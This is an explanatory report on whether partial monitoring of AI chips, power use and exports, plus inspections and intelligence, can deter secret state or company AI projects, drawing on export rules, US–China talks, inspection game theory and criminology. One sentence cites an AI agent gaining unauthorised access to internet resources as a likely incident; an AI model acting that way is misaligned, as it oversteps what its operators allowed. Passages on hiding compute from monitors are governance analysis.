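# Can partial monitoring of chips, energy use and exports deter clandestine AI development?

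## Clandestine AI projects and the monitoring that exists today

A clandestine AI project is the development of an AI system, on a strategically significant scale, that a state or company hides from governments or international bodies that are entitled to monitor it or are trying to. Governments that accept arms limits have always had to ask whether their rivals are secretly exceeding them, and proposals to limit or pause the most advanced AI systems raise the same question. Removing all doubt would require full surveillance of every relevant chip, every site and every use. Partial monitoring is cheaper and easier for states to accept, but it leaves a known chance of missing a violation. Whether that is enough depends on whether a would-be violator, unsure which traces of its project others would notice, decides not to try.

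### What a secret project would need

Developers train an AI model by having computers adjust billions of numerical settings until the model's outputs improve. A single processor would take too long, so developers spread the work over thousands of specialised chips, connected by fast networks, and run them for weeks or months. This processing capacity is called compute. Because chips differ widely in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of a single H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022, so a chip twice as fast counts as two.

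A rough calculation gives the scale. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the numerical precision common in training, and a well-run cluster gets perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. Ten thousand of them running for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) therefore perform about

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 operations.

That is somewhat more than outside estimates of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. A hundred thousand H100s would do the same work in ten days. Better methods keep lowering the compute needed for a given level of ability, so neither figure marks a fixed line between harmless and dangerous. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by RAND Corporation researchers, counts any use of thousands of AI chips for several months as large-scale.

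The number and type of chips largely determine how much electricity a project needs. One H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double that to about 1.4 kilowatts. Ten thousand chips need about 14 megawatts and 100,000 need about 140, equal to the average consumption of around 12,000 and 120,000 American homes. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the same number of H100e can run on less power, while a country that must rely on less efficient chips needs more. Almost all of this electricity ends up as heat, which the operator must remove with chillers or cooling towers. Many factories draw 14 megawatts but few draw 140, which is one reason large projects are much harder to hide.

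A clandestine project also needs people and time. Engineers write the training code and supervise the training, technicians replace failed parts, and builders, utilities and suppliers learn something about the project. Unless the organisers can take over an existing facility, they have to keep the project secret during construction as well as training.

A clandestine AI project may not need a secret building. Baker and colleagues distinguish hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, from undeclared work inside known data centres. A satellite might find a hidden site, but it will not show whether a known data centre is serving a chatbot or training a forbidden model. To determine that, an outsider needs some access to the chips, the records or the staff.

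### Whose rules would it break?

Discussions of secret AI development tend to conflate three different situations: a state breaking an AI agreement it has signed, a state evading another state's export controls, and a company evading its own government. These differ in what the violator has promised, who can punish it, and whether there is currently a rule to violate.

The rules that a state might agree to and then secretly break exist only as proposals. No treaty caps the size of a training run or requires a government to declare its data centres. An American or Chinese laboratory could train a very large model in an undisclosed building today without breaching any international limit on AI, even if the other country found it alarming.

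Export controls, by contrast, are in force and have recently expanded. They require a government licence before certain goods leave the country or, under American law, before foreigners pass them on. The United States bars sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirmed in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that Nvidia's older H200 is the best chip Chinese buyers can get under licence. Until November 2026 the rules dealt mainly with where the chips went, so a Chinese company could rent time on American chips in a third country without taking possession of them. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm that sells computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia and is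 suspected of diverting chips to China.

On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued a rule to close that route. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company headquartered in China or another restricted country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. The limit is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or roughly one megawatt of load at an estimated 1.4 kilowatts a chip. It applies to linked data centres taken together, so a customer cannot avoid it just by splitting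 a job between sites. Chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their owner later takes on such a customer.

The new rule relies heavily on companies checking one another. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), exporters must keep records of the checks that data centres make on their customers' ownership, and a supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use if a data centre refuses to provide this information. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, though recipients with American headquarters are exempt if they report monthly. The rule's legal basis is not entirely certain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, notes that BIS previously advised that supplying computing capacity fell outside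 its regulations, and that the agency had pressed Congress for a statute to cover it. The House has passed such a bill.

China never agreed to these rules, and its foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the November one, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The legal risk therefore falls mostly on exporters, middlemen and data-centre owners within reach of American penalties, and much less on the state that wants the compute. This makes smuggling a limited guide to how governments would behave under a treaty, because a trader weighs the risk of prison against profit, while a government weighs the risk of being caught breaking a promise against a military advantage.

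A company's own government is best placed to catch it hiding a project, because the government can demand records, question staff and enter buildings. But the rules such a project might break are still limited. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models that take more than 10^25 operations to train, a threshold that 10,000 H100s would pass in about a month. The duty applies to models for the European market, so it may not cover a system that a company keeps for its own use. California requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. Neither law requires a licence to train a model. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, a modest duty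 that covers two things a secret project needs.

### Who is watching now

Nobody runs a single system for finding clandestine AI projects. Several groups each see part of the picture, usually for some other purpose.

BIS and its counterparts abroad see licence applications, company records and the results of investigations. They know most about chips at the point of sale and less as the chips pass through resellers. Chip makers and cloud companies know a good deal about their customers, though mainly what those customers tell them. Neither the regulators nor the companies learn much about a project that a state wants to hide if the state makes the chips itself.

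Intelligence services can monitor such a state directly by recruiting informants, intercepting communications, and using satellites, sensors and other instruments to check its compliance from outside its territory. Arms controllers call these instruments national technical means. The phrase entered treaty language in 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's use of them to monitor missile forces. Spying needs no treaty or consent, so it is the one kind of monitoring that already works against an unwilling state. But Baker and colleagues think its effectiveness is unclear and note that third parties have trouble checking what it finds. A government may be sure of a violation but unable to show its evidence without revealing how it got it.

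Open-source researchers work from material anyone can obtain, such as satellite images, building permits, power contracts and company announcements. Epoch AI, a research institute, uses these sources to map large AI data centres. The method suits companies that build openly and want investors to know about it. It was not designed to find sites whose operators disguise the building and keep the paperwork out of public registers, so its success with open sites is weak evidence that it would find hidden ones.

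Under full surveillance, inspectors would have a register of every relevant chip from the factory onwards, know where each one was, and have a trustworthy record of what it computed. People monitoring AI today have partial sales records, a fair view of the largest buildings, and almost no independent information about what the chips inside are computing.

### Proposals for layered monitoring

Several groups have designed systems between these extremes. All use overlapping methods, so a violator who defeats one still has to get past the others. Baker and colleagues give the most detailed version, with six layers. Three involve hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three involve people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The proposal includes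 satellite images and open-source research only as less robust supplements.

Baker and colleagues believe that any one layer, fully built, could verify compliance by itself. They expect the hardware layers to remain open to circumvention until engineers make substantial progress on problems the paper lists, but they think whistleblower programmes and interviews could offer some assurance with little preparation. States now monitor each other through one of the six layers, intelligence, along with the supplements.

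Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, are more optimistic about timing, even though they start from deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They conclude that states could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Under one scheme, states would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and build a facility that both sides trust, where computers could check sensitive records without revealing them. Harack and colleagues expect AI in mobile devices, above all in weapons, to be much harder to verify. The two reports disagree less than they seem to, since Baker and colleagues are also asking for roughly a few years of serious effort, which nobody has yet made.

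Two other groups start with the agreement they want and then work out what monitoring it would need. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, has drafted an international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the scale of training and track AI chips to enforce the cap. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published "Plan A", which estimates how much compute could stay hidden despite partial monitoring.

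### The US–China dialogue

Any such agreement would need the United States and China, and in the autumn of 2026 the two governments began to talk regularly about AI. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired a first round in the United States in September, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, both governments announced a standing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which nearly match except that the American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI.

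An incident channel falls short of verification. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report such events. Washington and Beijing would then know more about firms at home, but each would learn only what the other chose to send, and a government with a secret project would hardly report it. Chinese participants seem to have wanted something firmer. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from the Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天, listed among the aims for November a shared grading of risks and rules on which incidents to report, how soon, and what should follow if a side failed to report them.

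Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observed that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be hard because counting chips or measuring power does not show who authorises a strike, and military AI is close to the area where Harack and colleagues expect the worst political obstacles. Back in Washington, Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain or when negotiations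 would start.

The second round of the dialogue was due on 27 November. Public reporting does not show whether it took place or what came of it. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The two presidents are expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

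## How an uncertain chance of detection can deter

People tempted to break a rule may hold back even when they are unlikely to be caught, if the consequences would be severe enough. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker applied this idea to crime, treating offending as a choice like any other, which people make when they expect to gain more than they lose. A small chance of a heavy penalty can therefore deter as well as a large chance of a light one. Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, an encyclopedia entry on the essay, explains that crime harms society but fighting it costs money, so the policy that minimizes the combined harm and expense leaves some crime undeterred.

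For secret AI development, the argument needs five premises:

1. A secret project large enough to be dangerous leaves traces.
2. Partial monitoring catches those traces often enough.
3. The would-be violator believes that it does.
4. Discovery comes early enough for others to impose a cost.
5. That cost, weighted by the chance of discovery, outweighs what the violator expects to gain.

If any one of these five is false, the argument fails. Research on verification has concentrated on the traces and how to detect them. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point to the money that a covert project would spend on chips and data-centre parts, and to the small number of people, hundreds to thousands, with the skills to contribute to frontier AI or chip-making. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 promising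 mechanisms, including a group aimed at covert projects. How often such methods would catch a real project and what would happen after detection are separate questions. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, end their analysis at detection and leave open what response would deter a violation.

### The threshold

Suppose a state is choosing between complying with an agreement and starting a secret project. Let G be what it gains if nobody discovers the project, C what it loses if somebody does, and p the chance of discovery. Compliance is worth 0. Discovery that comes too late for anyone to act on counts as no discovery at all. The state can then expect the project to bring

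(1 − p) × G − p × C.

This is greater than zero, so that violating pays, only if

p < G / (G + C).

If the possible gain equals the possible loss, the threshold is 0.5, and the monitors need a better than even chance of finding the project. If the loss is nine times the gain, the threshold falls to 0.1. If the gain is ten times the loss, it rises to about 0.91. The threshold depends only on the ratio of G to C, so analysts can calculate it without assigning a value to either.

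Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same rule with treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons in mind, but states it in terms of the chance of escaping detection. He finds that a state will comply if this chance is below 1/(1 + d/b), where d is the gain from an undetected violation and b is the sanction for a detected one. Replacing d with G and b with C gives the condition above.

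The formula also shows how large the penalty must be at a given level of monitoring. With a 50 per cent chance of discovery, the loss has to exceed the gain. At 20 per cent it has to be more than four times the gain, and at 5 per cent more than nineteen times. States may struggle to find penalties that large or to make them credible.

Deterrence depends on the value of p that the violator believes it faces, which may differ from the real one. The formula also assumes that the state is neutral about risk. A cautious government would give up at a lower chance of detection than the formula implies, while one that thinks it is losing anyway might go ahead even at a higher one.

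Monitoring that is good enough to deter states may still miss most violations. If a state would lose nine times as much by being caught as it would gain by going undetected, an 11 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter it, provided it weighs the risk correctly. A state that miscalculates, or does not care about the risk, would still have an 89 per cent chance of avoiding detection.

### Exposure over time

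The longer a secret project runs, the more likely monitors are to find it. If they have a 20 per cent chance of finding it in any one year, and the years are independent, the project's chance of staying hidden for three years is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. The chance of discovery is therefore about 49 per cent, rising to 59 per cent after a fourth year. If a state would gain as much from success as it would lose from discovery, a project is worth trying only if the chance of discovery is below 50 per cent. The three-year project is just worth trying, but the four-year project is not. A six-month project under the same monitoring has about an 11 per cent chance of being discovered.

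Treating each year's chance of detection as independent is a strong assumption. If the 20 per cent is the chance that satellite analysts see through a site's disguise, a disguise that fools them in the first year will probably fool them in the third, and the total risk stays close to 20 per cent. The total risk grows most when each year brings new ways of getting caught, such as new staff who might talk, another purchase of chips or a different kind of inspection.

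The remaining risk of detection also shrinks as a project goes on. A government that has kept a four-year project hidden for three years faces only the final year's 20 per cent risk. It has also spent most of the money and is close to its goal. The cumulative risk of detection therefore deters most before a project begins, and much less near the end.

The speed of a clandestine project matters for the same reason. If the monthly chance of discovery is constant, monitors with half as long to find a project need roughly twice that monthly chance to be as likely to find it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, includes this effect in a model of a pause in frontier AI between a leading country and a follower six months behind. In the main example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months,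 and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

Gan also finds that the time available shrinks during the pause even if both sides comply, because computing capacity keeps growing. A country that decides to cheat after two years could catch up in less than six months. The two countries would accept the cost of enough monitoring only until about month 19. Halving that cost extends the period to almost 32 months, and doubling it rules out the agreement from the start. The dates follow from values Gan assumed for illustration, so they are not forecasts. The broader finding that monitoring may deter cheating at the start of a pause but not later depends less on those values.

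### Why costly inspection leaves some cheating

So far p has been a fixed number, but in practice an inspector decides how much to inspect based on how much cheating they expect. Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s, at first for arms control. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the field, which now also covers auditing, insurance and environmental rules.

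In a simple example, an inspector decides whether to inspect, and a state decides whether to comply without knowing the inspector's choice. An inspection lowers the inspector's payoff by 1 and always finds a violation if there is one. An undetected violation lowers the inspector's payoff by 10 and raises the state's by 10. A detected violation lowers the state's payoff by 30 and the inspector's by 6, with 5 for the damage to the agreement and 1 for the inspection. Each cell lists the inspector's payoff first.

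| | State complies | State violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | −1, 0 | −6, −30 |
| Inspector stays away | 0, 0 | −10, +10 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the state always complies, the inspector saves money by staying away, but then the state does better by violating. That makes inspection worthwhile again, and once inspection is certain, the state complies again. The only stable outcome, which game theorists call an equilibrium, is for each side to choose at random, with probabilities that leave the other no reason to change.

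The inspector's probability depends on the state's payoffs. The state gets 0 if it complies and 10 × (1 − p) − 30 × p if it violates, where p is now the chance of an inspection. The two are equal when p is 10/40, or 25 per cent, which is G/(G + C) again.

The inspector's payoffs determine q, the probability that the state violates. Inspecting gives the inspector −1 × (1 − q) − 6 × q, which simplifies to −1 − 5q, and not inspecting gives −10q. These are equal when q is 1/5. So the inspector inspects a quarter of the time, the state violates a fifth of the time, and the inspector loses 2 on average.

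Harsher punishment does not reduce cheating in this game. If the state's penalty rises from 30 to 90, the violation rate stays at 20 per cent because the inspector responds by cutting the inspection rate from 25 to 10 per cent. Lowering the cost of an inspection from 1 to 0.5 does reduce cheating, to 10 per cent. In Avenhaus's basic arms control model, which leaves out inspection costs, the inspector has no reason to inspect less and full compliance can be stable.

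Avenhaus also applies the theory to ticket checks on Munich's public transport. The ideal share of journeys to check is the fare divided by the fine, so with a fare of 3 euros and a fine of 60 euros, inspectors would check one journey in twenty. Fines should then just cover the cost of the inspectors. In 1997, however, the city treasurer complained that inspectors were recovering only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests that the checks were not truly random and that habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check tickets, an advantage a state would also have if it could see inspectors coming.

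Signatories to an AI agreement may be unable to tolerate a 20 per cent chance of a secret project if one success could permanently change the balance of power, whereas a transport company can absorb a few unpaid fares. The signatories would want to know whether the inspector can do better than this equilibrium.

### The advantage of a public commitment

The inspector does much better if it announces an inspection rate that it cannot go back on. Suppose it commits to inspecting 26 per cent of the time, slightly more than in the equilibrium. Violating now gives the state 10 × 0.74 − 30 × 0.26, or −0.4, so the state complies. The inspector then loses only 0.26 on average, from carrying out inspections, instead of 2. This small increase in inspections is enough because the state knows that the inspector can no longer cut back when it expects compliance.

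Michael Maschler described this effect, known as inspector leadership, in 1966. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) proves it for two-by-two games with the same pattern of incentives and describes the commitment as a roulette wheel that determines in each period whether to inspect. Both sides can check the wheel's odds but neither knows the next result, so announcing the inspection rate does not reveal the dates. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) apply the same principle to cases where false alarms are possible. The inspector announces its procedures in advance and, under reasonable assumptions, the other side complies.

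A fixed number of inspections creates another problem, because the inspected state can count them. Von Stengel calculates when an inspector should make a single visit over three periods if the penalty for being caught equals the gain from cheating. The inspector should visit in the first period with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/4 and the third with probability 1/2. The third period is the most likely because an unused visit still deters cheating, whereas the state can cheat without risk once the visit has been made. Even if the inspector can commit to these odds, the state complies only while inspections remain. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead set an overall frequency of inspections and a public method of drawing lots, so that the risk never drops to zero.

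No government or agency has made such a commitment for AI. An international inspectorate could make one, with a budget that its members cannot easily cut in quiet years. An intelligence service would find it harder because, although it can be unpredictable, it can hardly publish how often it searches for hidden data centres, so a rival has to guess whether its attention has moved elsewhere.

### When the prize is very large

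The last premise can fail even if the inspector is reliable. A government might expect advanced AI to give it a decisive advantage, a lead so great that no rival could resist or catch up. If it values that advantage at a hundred times the penalty, it will go ahead unless the chance of discovery is above 99 per cent. Partial monitoring cannot achieve that, and full surveillance might not either. Raising the penalty helps only while others can still impose it, and they may not be able to once the government has that advantage.

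Fear of a rival can have the same effect as ambition. The basic formula gave compliance a value of 0. If compliance is instead worth V, violating pays only if

p < (G − V) / (G + C).

For a state whose G and C are both 10, the threshold is 50 per cent when V is 0. If the agreement is worth 5 to the state, because it lowers the risk of catastrophe or saves the expense of a race, the threshold falls to 25 per cent. But if the state suspects that its rival is already cheating, it may expect to lose by complying. At an expected loss of 5 the threshold is 75 per cent, and at a loss of 10 it is 100 per cent, because being caught would then be no worse for the state than complying.

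Gaps in monitoring improve a cheat's chance of escaping detection and make each side less sure that the other is complying. That doubt can lead a government to cheat even if it would have preferred a working agreement. Monitoring can therefore prevent cheating by reassuring a state that the other side is complying, as well as by making it fear being caught. Gan's model supports the idea that a more valuable agreement is easier to keep. In the model, if both countries carry out matching safety research and can verify it, they would keep the pause until about month 25 instead of month 19.

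The risk that a secret project ends in catastrophe for its owner too may not be enough to deter a state. Aarne and Petrie (2025) include this risk in a model of defection in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study of security hardware that would help chips enforce agreed rules. The model predicts that if the risk of catastrophe is high enough, no chance of winning would tempt a state to defect. Aarne and Petrie call that result unrealistic, because a state almost certain to win could give up part of its lead to proceed more carefully, which would make defection attractive again. The fear of catastrophe also deters a state much less if it believes that its rival is secretly running the same risk, because staying out would no longer prevent the disaster.

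### What secrecy does to the prize

The best reply to the objection is that a secret project is a poor way to win the prize, because it has fewer chips, hires from a smaller group of people, and spends effort on concealment that an open competitor can spend on research. As one indication of the handicap, *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that inspectors could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. G should therefore be the value of the prize multiplied by the chance that a hidden project wins it, minus the expense of trying. If the prize is worth ten times the penalty but an undiscovered project has only a 10 per cent chance of success, G is no larger than C. The threshold then drops from 91 per cent to 50 per cent, or lower once the state counts its expenses.

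Shrinking the project also makes it harder to find, so a state can accept a lower chance of success in return for a lower chance of discovery. In an invented example, the prize is again worth ten times the penalty, C, and there are no running costs. A large project has a 40 per cent chance of success if nobody finds it, and a 90 per cent chance of discovery. Its expected value is 0.1 × 4C − 0.9 × C, or −0.5C, so the state will not start it. A small project has a 5 per cent chance of success if nobody finds it, and a 20 per cent chance of discovery. Its expected value is 0.8 × 0.5C − 0.2 × C, or +0.2C, so the state will start it. Monitoring here deters the large project, which would be more dangerous if it went undetected, but not the small one.

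Monitoring has to deter projects of every size that could matter. In this example, the small project stops being worthwhile if its chance of success falls to 1 per cent. Whether small projects have so little chance depends on how heavily AI progress relies on large-scale computing. That will change as algorithms and chips improve, making small projects more promising but no easier to find.

A state may also decide to go ahead but split its chips between several sites, buy them slowly through middlemen and avoid hiring well-known researchers. Monitoring then slows the project without deterring it, but the delay allows more time for discovery. If the chance of discovery is 20 per cent a year and precautions stretch a one-year project to four years, the total chance rises from 20 to 59 per cent. A government that foresees this delay and added risk may decide not to start.

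If a government starts a secret project anyway, the value of the delay depends on how long the agreement has to last and what others do in the meantime. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, as Gan describes it, the United States and China would pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. A secret project that took four years instead of one could still finish before the pause ended. Until someone found it, the other side could not tell that deterrence had failed.

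## What a would-be violator believes about being caught

A government considering a secret AI project has to estimate its chance of discovery from its spies' reports, the monitors' public statements and what happened to others who tried, and its estimate can be too high or too low. For example, a state might plan to hide its chips in a warehouse and be willing to go ahead if it thinks the chance of discovery is below 50 per cent. If a contractor has already described the building to a foreign intelligence service, the real chance might be 80 per cent while the leaders believe it is 20. They would then start a project that would probably be discovered. If nobody has talked, the real chance might be only 20 per cent, but leaders who have heard a lot about satellites and informers might put it at 80 and give up a project that would probably have stayed hidden.

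Deterrence depends on how likely would-be violators think they are to be caught, which can differ from the actual chance. A new sensor that no rival hears about will expose more projects but discourage none. A reputation for catching violators can prevent violations even when monitoring is weak, as long as nobody tests it. Governments trying to prevent a dangerous system from being built have more reason to care about the perceived chance than police do, because they may find the system only after training has finished, whereas police can still arrest a thief after the theft.

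### Evidence from criminology

In Becker's theory, a heavier penalty can make up for a lower chance of punishment, but real offenders do not seem to respond that way. In *Deterrence*, a review for an American collection on criminal justice reform, Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters more effectively than the severity of the legal consequences.

Nagin finds five studies of imprisonment convincing, and four of them concern harsher punishment. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two serious convictions face 25 years or more in prison for a third. Helland and Tabarrok compared these people with others who had been tried for a second serious offence but convicted of a lesser one. Those facing a third strike were arrested about 20 per cent less often. In Richmond, Virginia, much longer federal sentences for gun crimes had no apparent deterrent effect. Lee and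 McCrary found almost no sudden drop in offending in Florida at 18, when the adult courts take over. Hjalmarsson found that young American men thought their risk of jail for car theft was 5.2 percentage points higher once they came of age, but she found no convincing evidence that they offended less.

In the fifth study, a randomised trial of ways to collect unpaid court fines, Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski found that the imminent threat of even a short jail term gave debtors a powerful incentive to pay. Nagin infers that a penalty has to hurt, but that lengthening an already long sentence adds little. His earlier review for economists, also called *Deterrence* (2013), likewise found that making long sentences longer had at most a modest effect.

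The best evidence on whether a higher chance of being caught deters crime comes from sudden changes in policing that had nothing to do with the crime rate. When German occupiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, robbery and other street crimes rose sharply, while fraud changed less. In Washington, police presence around the National Mall rose by perhaps half during four periods of high terrorism alert in 2002 and 2003, and there was a statistically significant fall in crime. In a randomised experiment by Sherman and Weisburd, police roughly doubled their patrols at some high-crime locations but not at others, and total crime calls fell by 6 to 13 per cent. Seven of nine evaluations of similar schemes found significant reductions, with no evidence that much crime had moved to the surrounding streets.

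Nagin credits most of this deterrent effect to officers being present before a crime happens. He doubts that faster responses to calls or better detective work raise the risk of arrest much. In AI monitoring, a resident inspector resembles the officer on patrol, and an intelligence analyst working from tips is closer to the detective.

In surveys, too, people who think punishment is likely report less offending or less intention to offend. Tyler (2024), in a paper on perceptual deterrence, ranks the likelihood of punishment as most important, followed by its speed and then its severity. Tyler adds that people's risk estimates often, but not always, shape their behaviour. Nagin is less sure about speed, which researchers have seldom measured, and an offender might prefer to serve a prison term sooner to get it over with.

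These findings weaken the case for relying on a small chance of a very large penalty. According to a bulletin from the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, even very harsh punishment does not deter offenders effectively if they think they are unlikely to be caught. If governments behave similarly, monitors should put raising a low detection rate ahead of adding to sanctions that are already severe.

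### From offenders to governments

Nagin points out that the certainty of punishment depends on the chances of arrest, prosecution, conviction and sentence. Nearly all the evidence that certainty deters concerns arrest. Penalising a secret AI project also takes several steps. If monitors have a 50 per cent chance of finding it, a 60 per cent chance of then convincing other governments, and a 50 per cent chance that those governments act, the chance of a penalty is only 15 per cent.

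Arrest alone can lead to lost work and the contempt of friends and family, and Nagin gives this as one reason arrest deters so well. A government that is caught may similarly lose its allies' trust before anyone imposes sanctions, but only if those allies learn of the discovery and believe it.

These effect sizes do not carry over to clandestine AI development. A 13 per cent fall in crime calls is a good result for a city, but an agreement that a single violation could wreck needs much stronger deterrence. Criminologists measure averages across many offenders, whereas only a few governments could run a large secret project, and each would make the decision rarely and after long planning. A ministry can also study where inspectors go before choosing a site, so the finding that crime did not move to nearby streets is weak evidence that a secret project would not move to avoid inspection. The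 Danish episode also suggests that visible policing affects fraud less than robbery, and a clandestine project is more like fraud because it depends on false records and a plausible front.

Criminology applies more directly to the people a project needs than to the state running it. A chip reseller or foreign engineer decides as an individual and can go to prison, so they may refuse a risk that the state would accept. The state's own citizens are harder to influence from outside, since they may fear their government's punishment for talking more than any foreign penalty for staying silent.

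### Hiding from an unknown observer

The argument for strategic uncertainty is that a violator who doesn't know which traces the monitors are watching has to think about all of them, instead of hiding only the watched ones.

Suppose a project leaves traces in five places: chip purchases, power use, buildings, staff and communications. Monitors can watch only two at a time, but they always find a trace there unless the violator has hidden it. A violator that knows which two they are watching can hide those traces and run no risk. If the monitors choose at random and keep the choice secret, leaving one trace exposed carries a 40 per cent chance of discovery, and leaving two exposed carries a 70 per cent chance. The violator must then hide all five to be safe, even though the monitors can still watch only two. A state that would go ahead at any risk below 50 per cent might hide four and leave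 the fifth exposed, but that is still twice as many as it would have to hide if it knew the monitors' choice.

Precautions take money, time and people, and can create new traces. A state could keep a large data centre off the public grid by generating its own electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers could power 100,000 H100s. But the state would then have to hide a reactor and its crew. Splitting the chips among many small sites would make them harder for inspectors to find, although Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programmes and records of who has held each chip could still work. They add that data centres need many specialised parts besides chips, so suppliers' documents might expose a project whose chip purchases left no trail.

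Secrecy inside the project also slows the work. Staff who know only their own part cannot easily spot each other's mistakes, and organisers who vet every recruit hire more slowly. This delay may matter more to a government in an AI race than the financial cost.

The argument is weaker if one disguise covers several traces. A company that trains a forbidden model inside a data centre it has already declared needs no new building or power line, and it has an innocent explanation for most of its staff. Strategic uncertainty also works only if the violator thinks somebody might be watching each trace. Koopmanschap and Barten say that public information gives little idea of what intelligence agencies could find by combining all their methods. That ignorance helps the monitors against a company, but less against a major power whose spies may know a good deal about the agencies' methods.

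### Random or announced monitoring

Keeping monitors' locations secret can also backfire. The economist Edward Lazear showed why in the working paper *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (2004), using a model of speeding in a city with too few police to patrol every road.

Suppose 10 police officers can each watch one mile of a 100-mile road. A driver gains 1 from each mile of speeding, and the fine is 5. If the officers' positions are secret and random, the chance of a fine on any mile is 10 per cent. The expected fine is 0.5, which is less than the gain, so the driver speeds everywhere. If the police announce their positions, the driver slows down on the 10 watched miles, so announcing works better than secrecy. With a fine of 20, secrecy works better. The expected fine is then 2, so the driver obeys the limit on all 100 miles, but if the police announced their positions, the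 driver would speed on 90 of them.

In general, with P officers, Z miles, a benefit V from speeding and a fine K, announcing is better when

K × P/Z < V < K.

Secrecy is better when the fine (K) multiplied by the chance of being fined (P/Z) is greater than the benefit of speeding (V). Drivers in this example keep that benefit even if an officer stops them, so the chance of a fine needed to deter them is V/K. The threshold is slightly different for a state that loses its project when caught.

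Police can also combine the two methods. With a fine of 5, they could announce that they will patrol at random within just under 50 of the miles. The chance of a fine on each of those miles is then slightly more than 20 per cent, which is enough to deter speeding on all of them. Over the July 4 weekend in 2004, the California Highway Patrol announced that it would look for drunk drivers along a 250-mile stretch of motorway.

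Drivers differ in how much they want to speed, and the best policy depends on that too. In Lazear's numerical example, which is about exam questions but applies equally well to roads, temptation varies between 0 and 1, the penalty is 0.5, and there are 10 checks for every 100 opportunities. When strong temptation is common, secret random checks deter only about 0.25 violations per 100 opportunities, while announced checks deter 2.5. When weak temptation is common, secret checks deter almost 10 and announced checks 7.5. The published version, *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), therefore recommends concentrating incentives on the people who find the desired behaviour hardest.

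The economist Jan Eeckhout reached a similar conclusion in a study of police crackdowns in Belgium. The Barcelona School of Economics explains that announcing a crackdown on one road makes habitual speeders there sure that police will be watching, while patrols spread thinly over all roads give them little to fear.

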